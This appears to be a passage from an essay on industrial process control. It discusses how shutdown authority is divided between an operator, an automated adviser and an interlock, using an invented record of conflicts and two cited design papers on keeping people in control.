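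The night operator's alarm calls for a shutdown, but the adviser recommends continuing. Suppose a technician can read the separate gauge in time on two nights out of three, the gauge is always right, and the plant shuts down when there is no reading. In the 95 cases of this conflict in the invented record, the plant would have shut down for all five real events and avoided about 60 of the 90 needless shutdowns.

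If the adviser recommends a shutdown but there is no alarm and the operator doesn't respond, the system calls the supervisor and lets the process continue. An automatic shutdown would give the adviser control of the process whenever the operator was busy. Continuing is reasonable because the interlock still works. If it didn't, the plant would have lost its last automatic protection, so the system would shut down by default.

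*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that automation always defer to people and that users keep ultimate control in every situation, which conflicts with letting the interlock act without a veto. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, and that case is a strong argument against letting one faulty sensor override a pilot. The interlock, however, acts only when two sensors agree, and its action leaves the process safe. If a sudden shutdown could damage the cooling system or release gas, the operator would need a way to stop it, and the plant would need a safer default, such as reducing the feed.

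A plant could also vary these rules with the quality of its data. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (2026) proposes something similar for logistics equipment, assigning decision authority according to how well the system can observe a machine and how recent and consistent its information about that machine is. The plant could stop the adviser from making recommendations once its pressure data were more than ten seconds old. Giving the adviser more authority when the data were good would be riskier, because the operator would have to keep track of whether she or the adviser was in charge. If the plant does this, it should change the adviser's authority between shifts or after an announced handover, not during the 90 seconds she has to decide.
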